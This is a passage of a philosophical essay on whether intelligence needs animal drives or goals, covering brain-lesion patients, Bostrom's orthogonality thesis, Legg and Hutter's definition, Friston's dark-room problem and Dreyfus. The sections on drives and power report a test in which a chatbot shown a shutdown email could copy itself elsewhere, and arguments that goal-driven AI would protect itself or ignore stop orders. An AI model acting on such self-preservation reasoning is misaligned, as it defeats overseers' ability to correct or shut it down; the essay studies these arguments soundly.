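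The weak reading is true because such people exist. But the children in Pakistan still had hunger, thirst and affection for their families, and they had adults to tell them what was dangerous. Any of these could have helped them learn.

### People who stop acting for themselves

A rarer condition comes closer to removing all the drives at once. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) described a previously healthy young man who developed a brain disease after a wasp sting. He had compulsions without anxiety and a "mental vacuum", though his intellectual capacities were almost normal. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) reported three patients who became almost completely inert after poisoning damaged their brains. Their intellectual capacities were normal,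 and the inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Brain scans showed damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start and select actions.

Laplane and Dubois named the syndrome auto-activation deficit in their 2001 paper of that title. Patients typically say that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* classifies the syndrome as the most severe form of apathy.

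Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, stopped swimming and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter jumping in to rescue him. Doctors later found two large tumours in his brain, one pressing on his basal ganglia. He spent whole days in bed without getting bored, and his wife said that he would have starved if she had not told him to eat. Patients like him can pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them on.

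These patients seem to have the internal state of a drive without the push to act that normally comes with it. Scientific American reports that they feel hunger and pain. One eighteen-year-old woman sat on a beach for several hours after the shade had moved and got second-degree burns, although she felt the heat.

In an experiment reported in *Disconnecting force from money*, patients squeezed a hand grip, either at a strength the experimenters had asked for or to win different amounts of money. They could follow the instructions. Their skin also showed the usual small electrical response to larger sums, so the prize registered with them, but they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake.

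The most detailed evidence on how drive relates to thinking comes from a patient, LD. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes his case over three years. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen assistant who spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke up, he did not talk or start any activity unless prompted. At his first assessment, four months after the overdose, he could complete only part of the testing because he lacked initiative.

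| Test | Normal score | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning about patterns) | 100 ± 15 | not tested | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | not tested | 79 | 84 |
| Mattis scale (general mental function) | 140 ± 4 | 111 | 124 | 127 |
| Card sorting, categories found | 5 ± 1 | not tested | 2 | 3 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | not tested | 3 | 9 |

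Between 15 and 36 months, LD's scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He began choosing films and going shopping, and he reported having dreams again. His reasoning about patterns had been average while he was still very inert, and it did not improve when his drive returned, which suggests that the lack of drive had not been impairing it.

LD's planning and mental flexibility were poor throughout, so he is not an example of a healthy intellect without drive. Riveros and colleagues cite clearer cases. One patient with damage to the lower part of the pallidum, one of the basal ganglia, lost the ability to start things but had no trouble planning. Another, with damage to the upper part, had the opposite pattern. The researchers concluded that motivation and thinking depend on largely separate circuits. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal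 Ganglia Disease* similarly treats motivation as a separate function, between emotion and action.

This is good evidence for Sutherland's view that drives are not part of the processing, at least in adults. But somebody else's request replaced the drive that the patient would normally have supplied. Mr. M might look as intelligent as ever on a test that an examiner keeps going, but he could not get himself lunch when left alone. These patients had also grown up with normal drives, and LD had 26 years to learn to reason before he lost his.

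### Damasio's patient Elliot

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a different sort of failure in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour and frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Afterwards his intelligence scores were still in the superior range, and his memory and language were normal. On a standard test of moral reasoning, he reached a level that, according to Damasio, only 11 per cent of middle-class American men reach by 36.

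He still lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture and divorced twice. At work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance to the case. In the laboratory he could list many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, and then say that he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio noticed that Elliot talked about his misfortunes without distress and felt little when he looked at disturbing pictures. He proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as bad before a person has thought them through, leaving only a few to consider. Elliot lacked these signals, so he had to weigh every option. Damasio's proposal is close to what Dreyfus said about relevance, and it counts against the idea that drives and feelings only supply goals for a separate reasoning system to pursue.

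But Elliot still had his drives. He got hungry and thirsty, and he had goals such as making money. He lacked the feeling that should have helped him choose how to reach them. He also did very well on tests of reasoning, so his case counts against Sutherland only if intelligence includes running one's own life sensibly. Most people would probably say it does, although they would also hesitate to call Elliot unintelligent.

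Damage in infancy has different effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two adults who had damaged the same part of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both had normal scores on general intelligence tests. Unlike Elliot, they reasoned badly about social and moral problems as well as behaving badly. Children may need certain feelings to learn things that adults can still know after losing those feelings. There were only two patients, and brain damage rarely removes a single function cleanly, but this is the kind of evidence most needed to test whether intelligence can be separated from drives.

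No human case can test the strong reading. A baby with no hunger, thirst or reaction to pain would not cry for milk or suck when someone offered it, and nobody has described such a baby growing up to be intelligent.

### Machines without hunger or pain

Machines offer a test of the strong reading, because they never had bodily drives. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures in the same area of mathematics. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before.

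Language models are AI systems that learn first to predict text and then, usually, to be useful. They have no blood sugar that can fall or tissue that can be injured. Developers often use rewards to train them, but such a reward only adjusts the model during training. It is not a state like thirst, which keeps pushing a person until she drinks.

The strong reading is therefore true of systems that people have built, provided that proving difficult theorems counts as intelligent behaviour. Theorem proving seems as clear an example of such behaviour as any. These models may still need a goal of some kind, but that is a separate question, because Sutherland removed only the drives.

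Dreyfus might reply that machines should do best at mathematics. He accepted that a fully defined system such as chess has a finite number of concepts for a program to search, and argued that everyday life does not. But language models can also handle Taylor's racing example. If someone asks a model how a jockey whose mother has just died might ride, its answer will cover grief and concentration and leave out the second cousin. Nobody had to label the death as relevant to betting. Dreyfus was right that programmers could not list such connections in advance, but a machine can learn them without needs of its own.

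A better reply is that these models were trained on text written by people who had drives. What those people chose to write about reflects what they were hungry for, afraid of or interested in. The models may be able to identify what matters in a horse race only because millions of people with bodies have already sorted the important facts from the unimportant ones.

This is probably true, but it addresses a slightly different question. Sutherland's claim was about what an intelligent system has, and a system can learn from thirsty people without being thirsty itself. The reply does weaken the more ambitious claim that intelligence could have arisen in a world where nothing had ever had a drive, but Sutherland did not make that claim, at least not in the sentences Dreyfus quoted.

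DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became better than any human player. Its way of judging moves did not come from people. But people did supply the rules and the definition of winning, and the rules of a board game determine in advance which facts can matter. AlphaZero therefore shows that a machine can learn without copying creatures that have drives, but only in the sort of closed world that Dreyfus had already set aside.

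Another version of the reply is that a model might pick up something like the drives themselves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggested that an AI made by copying a person's brain in detail might inherit that person's motivations. A language model copies people's writing rather than their brains, so the inheritance would be much less direct. It might still learn to behave as if it were afraid of dying, because people often write as if they were. It would then have the habit without the bodily state that goes with it in humans. If the habit influenced its behaviour strongly enough, someone could reasonably call it a drive. But there is no reason to think the model needs the habit to prove theorems.

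### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Forty-four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a claim similar to Sutherland's. He thought that an intelligent alien would probably have motives to do with food, temperature, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He wrote that one could "easily conceive" of an AI whose only fundamental goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

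Bostrom developed this into the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a given end. He allowed a few exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also said that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a very intelligent machine a particular goal would be easy.

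Bostrom's orthogonality claim is about which goals an intelligent system can have, while Sutherland's separability claim is about whether it can lack the drives of animals. Orthogonality allows a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to eat, or one whose only final goal is to count sand. Separability could be true even if orthogonality were false. If all sufficiently intelligent beings came to see counting sand as a waste of time and devoted themselves to justice instead, they still would not have to feel hunger.

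Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, do think that intelligence might affect goals in this way. They criticize a familiar argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that a machine with any level of intelligence can have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

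The prediction that machines will overtake people is about *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities, including the ability to ask whether what one is doing is worthwhile. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone who grew up wanting to count sand could also reconsider that goal. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a fixed goal.

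Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence alone would be dangerous. A program that thinks only about the chessboard threatens nobody. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They see no good reason why a program that can realise this could not also realise that some goals are better than others.

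Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could certainly consider other goals but might not accept them. Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips asks whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Protecting ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its old goal. Häggström compared this to a clever person's refusal to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. More intelligence makes people less likely to accept a false claim, and by the machine's standard it is false that ecosystems matter more than paperclips.

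He allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the AI that wants paperclips changed its goal, and promised to look after a mountain of paperclips if it did. The first AI should agree to stop wanting paperclips, because more paperclips would survive that way.

The reply works well for a machine with one fixed final goal, but it proves less than it seems to. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why a machine whose final goal was to make paperclips could not come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never simply been to make paperclips. On that definition, no change of mind through reflection could count against the thesis. It is also unclear whether the systems people build will have fixed final goals, and Häggström himself says it is debatable whether humans have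 them. He admits that *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, leaves part of the question unsettled.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also criticizes people for defending orthogonality as a theoretical possibility and then treating it as a reason to think that hostile AI is likely. Similarly, Sutherland could imagine an intelligent system without drives, but that didn't show that anybody could build one. Such systems now exist, but it is still unclear whether an intelligent system can be built with any goal whatsoever.

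### From having no drives to wanting no power

Some scientists have argued that people should not be afraid of AI because intelligence can exist without drives. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complained that frightening stories about AI project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Sutherland had also called the survival drives parochial. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, on a page from UCSB (2023), compared AI systems to Buddhas, teachers who contemplate without desire. He thought it would be insane to give them desires and the ability to act.

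The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the fullest case that an intelligent system could lack drives, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself, and that it does not create a desire to dominate any more than horns do. Animals have survival instincts because of natural selection, but AI systems did not evolve, so they did not need such an instinct. They add that seeking dominance seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, are among the cleverest animals and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

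This is a good argument that AI systems need not have a survival drive. LeCun and Zador go further and conclude that an accidental takeover by AI is very unlikely. To reach that conclusion, they must also assume that a system without a survival drive would have no other reason to protect itself or gain power. Bostrom had already rejected this assumption in 2012, because a system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist.

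AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton first described AI systems as wanting to survive, but later gave a reason for self-protection that requires no survival drive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines his account of a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email saying that the company was about to shut it down, with details of how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked him whether the AI model Claude had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. People do not usually value survival as a subgoal, so his answer gives a reason to expect self-protection even in a system without anything like a human drive.

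The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closer to the premise that LeCun and Zador need. In *What Does AI Want?*, he objects that most stories about AI takeover assume that AI systems will be agents with unified goals or drives, as people are. If a system has no such goal, survival cannot help it to achieve one. This objection may well hold for a program that answers one question and stops, but it is less convincing for a system that works for hours on an assigned task.

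The American neuroscientist and engineer Jeff Hawkins bases his version on the anatomy of the brain. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that intelligence belongs mainly to the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which learns a model of the world, while hunger and fear come from older parts. When the older parts produce hunger, the neocortex might find one route to food along a river and another through a field where tigers live, and the older parts then react to the tigers. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show people how to get somewhere but has no goals of its own.

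Many neuroscientists dislike this division because the neocortex depends on constant exchanges with older structures. But patients with auto-activation deficit fit it surprisingly well. Their damage is in the basal ganglia, which Hawkins counts as old, and they seem to have kept the map but lost the impulse to use it.

Hawkins concludes that a machine will have dangerous motives only if its designers deliberately put them in. He considers the worry that a machine might carry out its first instruction and refuse to stop, and asks why anyone would design it to ignore all later requests. But designers could build such a machine unintentionally. A machine whose only goal is to finish its first task has a reason to ignore an order to stop, because obeying would leave the task unfinished. Hawkins also thinks it improbable that a machine could get enough resources to resist everyone who tried to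 stop it. That is a separate argument about how much control people give to machines, and it would matter just as much if the machines had drives.

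## Whether intelligence needs a goal at all

Hawkins compared the neocortex to a map, but hardly anyone would call a paper map intelligent, perhaps because it has no goals. This problem did not arise for Sutherland, because he removed hunger and pain from his imagined system but kept its goals. Other writers have argued that a system without goals could not be intelligent. Some define intelligence in terms of goals, while Watanabe and Dreyfus argued that a mind has to care about something before it can sort objects into kinds or notice which facts matter.

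### Intelligence as achieving goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field in the 1950s, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength and money, so a weak person may be just as intelligent as a weightlifter about getting a piano upstairs. The definition does not strictly imply that an intelligent system must have a goal, because people can keep an ability while they have no use for it, as an archer does when there is no target.

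Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, likes McCarthy's definition but has pointed out that it leaves open what it means to have a goal. In a short 2016 piece, summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour, so whether it has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who knows how a thermostat's switch works gains little by adding that it wants the room at 20 degrees. A chess player facing AlphaZero cannot follow its calculations, and does much better to assume that it wants to win.

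By September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton*, Sutton was using the word more strictly. He called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and denied that language models have one. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sutton answered that this isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. In training, the next token is the same whatever the model predicts.

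Sutton then turned from goals to knowledge. When a program that learns by reinforcement makes a move, the reward it receives can show that the move was a mistake. A language model receives no such reward when it answers a user, and an unexpected reply does not change the model. Sutton concluded that there is no right thing for such a model to say. In his view, it can only predict what people would say about the world and lacks the model of the world that people have.

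Patel objected that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton conceded that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. He thought the physical world was different, because there a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. This is a large concession, because it allows a goal to come from outside the system and covers the models that have since proved open conjectures.

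About a week later Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued that imitation and reinforcement learning differ only in degree. Patel treats predicting text as a game one token long, with a reward that depends on how well the model predicted the token. The comparison is less convincing than it sounds because a player's moves in a real game affect what the player faces next, but a model's guesses about a fixed text do not, which was Sutton's objection. Patel has a better argument from how developers train models, first to imitate and then with rewards for results, such as working code. Patel thinks this second stage turns the model into an agent with goals.

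Sutton's own test from 2016 supports Patel. A model asked to repair a faulty program might read the files, change a line, run the tests, and try something else if they fail. An onlooker could predict most of this by assuming that the model's goal is to make the tests pass, and would find it very hard to predict any other way.

Sutton now seems to accept part of this. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he aims his criticism at "ordinary" generative AI, which produces variations without testing them. He counts AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and Claude Code, which writes software, among systems capable of real discovery, because a proof checker or a test run evaluates what they produce. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of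 intelligence. He still objects, fairly, that they stop learning when their training ends, but a system that has stopped learning can still have a goal.

Even if intelligence needs a goal, Sutton does not think it needs any particular one, and Sutherland could have agreed. When Patel asked what a general learning system should seek, Sutton replied that the reward function is "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts.

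An intelligent system may not need goals of its own. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reply to the interview, pointed out that a servant can be intelligent in pursuing someone else's goals. Another commenter observed that bacteria seek food and avoid hazards without being intelligent, so having one's own goals is not enough for intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

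In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed the goal-based definition of intelligence mathematically. After comparing ten definitions from psychology, they settled on the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, an agent needs a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and cats. Legg and Hutter therefore used a reward that comes from the environment, as a dog's treats come from its trainer.

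Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one.
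- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total never exceeds 1, so they do not have to decide how steeply to discount later rewards.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it. Most random strings of that length have no short program.
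- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

The figures in this example are invented, and the complexities are much too low.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess machine's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
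| Small maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.15 |

The chess machine is perfect at the hardest task but scores far lower than a mediocre learner that can do a bit of everything. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation.

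Legg and Hutter justify the weights by *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the principle. It is also impossible to calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter admit this and offer the formula as a definition, not as a practical test.

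In this formula, all the goals come from the environments. V counts the reward an agent collects, whether or not the agent wants it. The chess program with reversed scores is just as skilful as before, but it would now do worse at chess than a program that moves at random. A grandmaster bored by the rewards would also score badly. A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at pursuing goals set by others, but a low score may come from inability or indifference.

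Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective. They set this aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical effect. This is a good reason for a tester to supply a goal, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system needs one of its own. A doctor cannot measure the grip of a patient who refuses to squeeze, but the hand may still be strong. Similarly, patients with auto-activation deficit can do well on a test when an examiner keeps it going.

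### Two swans and a duckling

Watanabe's argument does not depend on a definition of intelligence. A *predicate* is anything that is true or false of an object, such as "is white". Watanabe proved in 1969 that if all predicates count equally, every pair of different objects shares the same number of predicates. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

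The theorem treats predicates as the same if they are true of the same objects, so each predicate amounts to a grouping of objects. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, have eight possible groupings: none of them, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each pair of birds appears together in exactly two of these: the two swans in AB and ABC, swan A and the duckling in AC and ABC, and swan B and the duckling in BC and ABC.

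Every pair of objects shares the same number of groupings, however many objects there are. With *n* objects there are 2 to the power *n* groupings, and each pair appears together in a quarter of them. Ten objects, for example, have 1,024 groupings, and each pair shares 256. Pairs are still equal if we also count the groupings that leave out both objects, because any two objects then agree on half of the total.

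The two swans belong together only if some predicates count more than others. AC naturally seems a silly grouping because only an artificial predicate like "is either swan A or the duckling" picks it out, whereas "white" picks out the two swans. But setting aside the artificial predicate means no longer counting all predicates equally. If "white" counts three times and every other predicate once, the swans have a similarity of 3 + 1 = 4, while either swan and the duckling have a similarity of 1 + 1 = 2.

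According to Dreyfus, Watanabe concluded that people's judgements of importance depend on their values, whereas a machine has only objectives. This may describe people well, but Watanabe's theorem shows only that a classifier must weight some predicates more heavily than others, wherever the weights come from.

Some weights come from anatomy. Human eyes respond to light but not to radio waves, so people use colour rather than radio reflection to sort objects, although nobody chose this. Other weights can come from experience. A program that has seen thousands of birds can learn that white feathers tend to go with long necks, and that belonging to an arbitrary pair of birds doesn't predict any other feature. It can then give more weight to the features that help it predict the others.

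A learner cannot get all its weights from data. Cullen Schaffer proved in 1994 that, averaged over all possible patterns, no method of learning does better than random guessing on cases it has not seen. A method that does better than guessing on some kinds of pattern must do worse on others, so a learner has to start with some bias about which patterns to expect.

Simplicity is the obvious candidate. Watanabe listed it, along with elegance, among the vague criteria people use to choose between hypotheses. Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity exact, so this criterion at least need not be vague or emotional. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single word for "swan A or the duckling" and no word for "white", the silly grouping would be the simpler one. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and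 that this number is small for "reasonable" machines. Calling some machines reasonable again favors some descriptions over others, but that preference is built into the machine, which doesn't have to want anything.

A statistical bias can still sort things badly for a particular purpose. Death caps look so much like edible paddy straw mushrooms that people have died after confusing them. A program that learned only from photographs would probably put the two close together, which would be correct as a summary of their appearance. If its data included what happened to people who ate them, it could learn to tell them apart, but the difference might be one detail among thousands. A hungry person needs that detail to outweigh all the others. Classification therefore requires a bias, and to be useful it also requires a purpose, but that purpose can belong to the people who use the system.

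### Which facts matter

Dreyfus thought that purpose matters much earlier, because it affects what people perceive. Someone who thinks an apple is wax will see a hazy film on it as dust, while someone who thinks it is fresh may see moisture. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk is briefly disoriented, and tastes neither water nor milk. The mouthful makes sense only once they guess what it is, and they guess milk rather than petrol because they are having a meal.

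Dreyfus used such examples to argue that people are always engaged in some task that makes certain things stand out, and that they have tasks because they have needs. In his view, they do not first collect bare facts and then decide which ones are important. A computer has neither tasks nor needs, so it starts from a large store of what Dreyfus called "neutral data" and has to work out the relevance of each item. Dreyfus compared this to a science without a *paradigm*, a model example of good research. Thomas Kuhn thought that all the facts would seem equally relevant in such a science. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote in his preface to Dreyfus's book that Dreyfus saw computers as limited less by being mindless than by "having no body".

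In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers. He argued that people's impressions of how they think do not show how a machine must work to get the same result, and reveal little about the brain. For example, a clear sky looks smooth, although the retina registers it with separate cells. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, as if there were no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

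Papert was right that introspection cannot settle the matter. But Dreyfus's argument predicts that a machine without needs will do badly at tasks in which nobody has told it what matters.

Paid freelance work is a good test of this, because a client's brief leaves most things out. Someone who orders a floor plan will not mention that people must be able to get into the bathroom. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

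In the thirteen months after October 2025, the best score rose more than sixteenfold, although nobody had given the models a body or a need for food. This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine must have bodily needs to pick out what matters in ordinary work. A follower of Dreyfus could have treated the earlier failure rate of 97.5 per cent as confirmation of that claim. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects. It may have failed some of these because it missed what the client cared about, but a model can also understand a client and be unable to produce the work, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

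The index cannot test all of Dreyfus's view, because every project comes with a client's goal. An agent that does well has picked out what is relevant to that goal, but it did not have to decide for itself what was worth doing.

### Borrowed relevance

Language models probably take their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has contrasted these models with animals, noting that zebras can walk as soon as they are born because evolution has somehow encoded the wiring for it in their DNA (ishankhire, 2026, *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*). Language models have no such history and learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls the models "ghosts", according to Zvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

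Language models that inherit people's sense of what matters should also inherit their mistakes. One commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* imagined replacing everything about the origin of life in a model's training data with plausible but subtly wrong theories, and expected the model to just repeat them. Patel, presenting Sutton's side of the argument, wrote that a model trained on text from 1900 would not come up with relativity. Both are thought experiments, and a student who had read only the wrong theories might not do any better.

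Training with rewards gives models a second source of relevance. When a model learns to write code that passes tests, a detail matters if it affects the tests, even if nobody has written about it. But people also choose the tests. Patel, again on Sutton's behalf, described these training environments as playgrounds that humans have furnished. Human needs therefore still influence the model, although less directly than through text.

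People also learn from others what is relevant. In his interview with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people learn to hunt seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could work all of this out alone. Young hunters copy their elders, and so learn to pay attention to things whose importance they may not understand. Sutton accepted the example but thought such imitation was a small addition to the trial and error that humans share with other animals.

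A young hunter also gets hungry, which gives him a reason to hunt that no language model has. But he would not know from hunger alone which details of the bait matter. He learns that from other people, and a language model can learn much of it from what they have written.

### The dark room

Another commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggested dropping reward from the theory of intelligence. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would still learn useful abstractions and a model of the world, because it would have to compress what it observed. Language models in their first stage of training are good evidence for this. However, they do not choose what they read, whereas an animal can move and so partly chooses what it observes next. If an animal only tried to reduce its prediction errors, the easiest way would be to go where nothing happens.

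Critics raised the *dark-room problem* against the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, who had proposed that brains work to minimise surprise. Friston defined surprise as −ln(p), where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. An agent in a dark, silent room might be 99 per cent sure that the darkness will continue, and its surprise when it does is only 0.01. In a busy street, the agent might give each new sight a probability of one in a thousand, which makes the surprise 6.9. An agent that only minimised surprise should therefore find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starved.

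Friston discussed the problem with the computer scientist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which they wrote as a conversation. They reply that how surprising a situation is depends on the agent's model. Evolution has given most animals a model in which they are usually fed and surrounded by things to see, so they find a dark room surprising and leave. An animal that had evolved to live in such a room would stay.

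This solves the problem, but the expectation of being fed now serves the same function as hunger. Suppose an animal expects to have 10 units of food in its body, and its expectation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Its surprise then rises with the square of the shortfall, so being 1 unit short adds 0.5 and being 4 units short adds 8. For one choice of exponents, Keramati and Gutkin's drive also rises with the square of a single deficit. An animal that minimised this surprise would look for food much as a hungry animal does.

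The expectation must also be unusually resistant to evidence. A woman who waits for the eight o'clock bus every morning and never sees it will stop expecting it after a week or two. If an animal revised its expectations in the same way, it would come to expect an empty stomach after a week without food, and would then have no reason to eat. To keep the animal alive, the expectation has to persist despite all the evidence against it and push the animal to act until its body matches the expected state, which makes it a drive even if it is called something else.

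Friston could reply that he has explained what drives are and never meant to do without them. That position is reasonable and fits Sutherland's claim that heredity builds the survival drives into the brain. It also means the theory cannot show how an animal could manage on prediction alone. A language model in its first stage of training avoids the dark room only because its developers choose the text. If it could choose its own text and its only aim were prediction, it would do best to read the same page over and over.

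## Whether a need is known only once it is met

A set point, an inherited expectation of food and a programmer's reward all fix what counts as success before the search begins. Dreyfus thought human needs are different, because there is nothing specific for a person to find out about a need until something satisfies it. If he was right, people cannot have inherited a list of their needs, and a programmer cannot write one for a machine.

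Dreyfus took the idea that a need is known only once it is met from the American philosopher Samuel Todes, and applied it to AI. Todes had completed a dissertation on the human body at Harvard in 1963. In the published version, *Body and World*, he argued that the structure of the body, such as having a front and a back and needing to keep its balance, helps make experience of objects possible.

### Creative discovery

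Dreyfus presented the argument as an improvement on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who had traced human concern to a basic need to understand one's own existence. Dreyfus thought this explained why things matter to people at all, but not why any particular thing does. He also objected that it made all human activity look like art, in which people do not fully know what they are aiming at until they achieve it. He argued that many human goals are quite explicit, but that a need does resemble art in this way the first time something satisfies it.

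His argument has five steps.

1. A person first feels a need as restlessness or discomfort, without knowing what would end it.
2. She has no definite criterion for judging in advance what would end it, so she has to search.
3. When something gratifies her, her need becomes a need for that thing.
4. She then believes that she needed that thing all along, which hides the fact that her need was not specific before.
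5. People therefore do not start life with a genetic table of needs that they gradually uncover.

Todes called this first satisfaction a *creative discovery*. It is a discovery because the person cannot simply decide what will satisfy her, and creative because she becomes someone who needs this particular thing.

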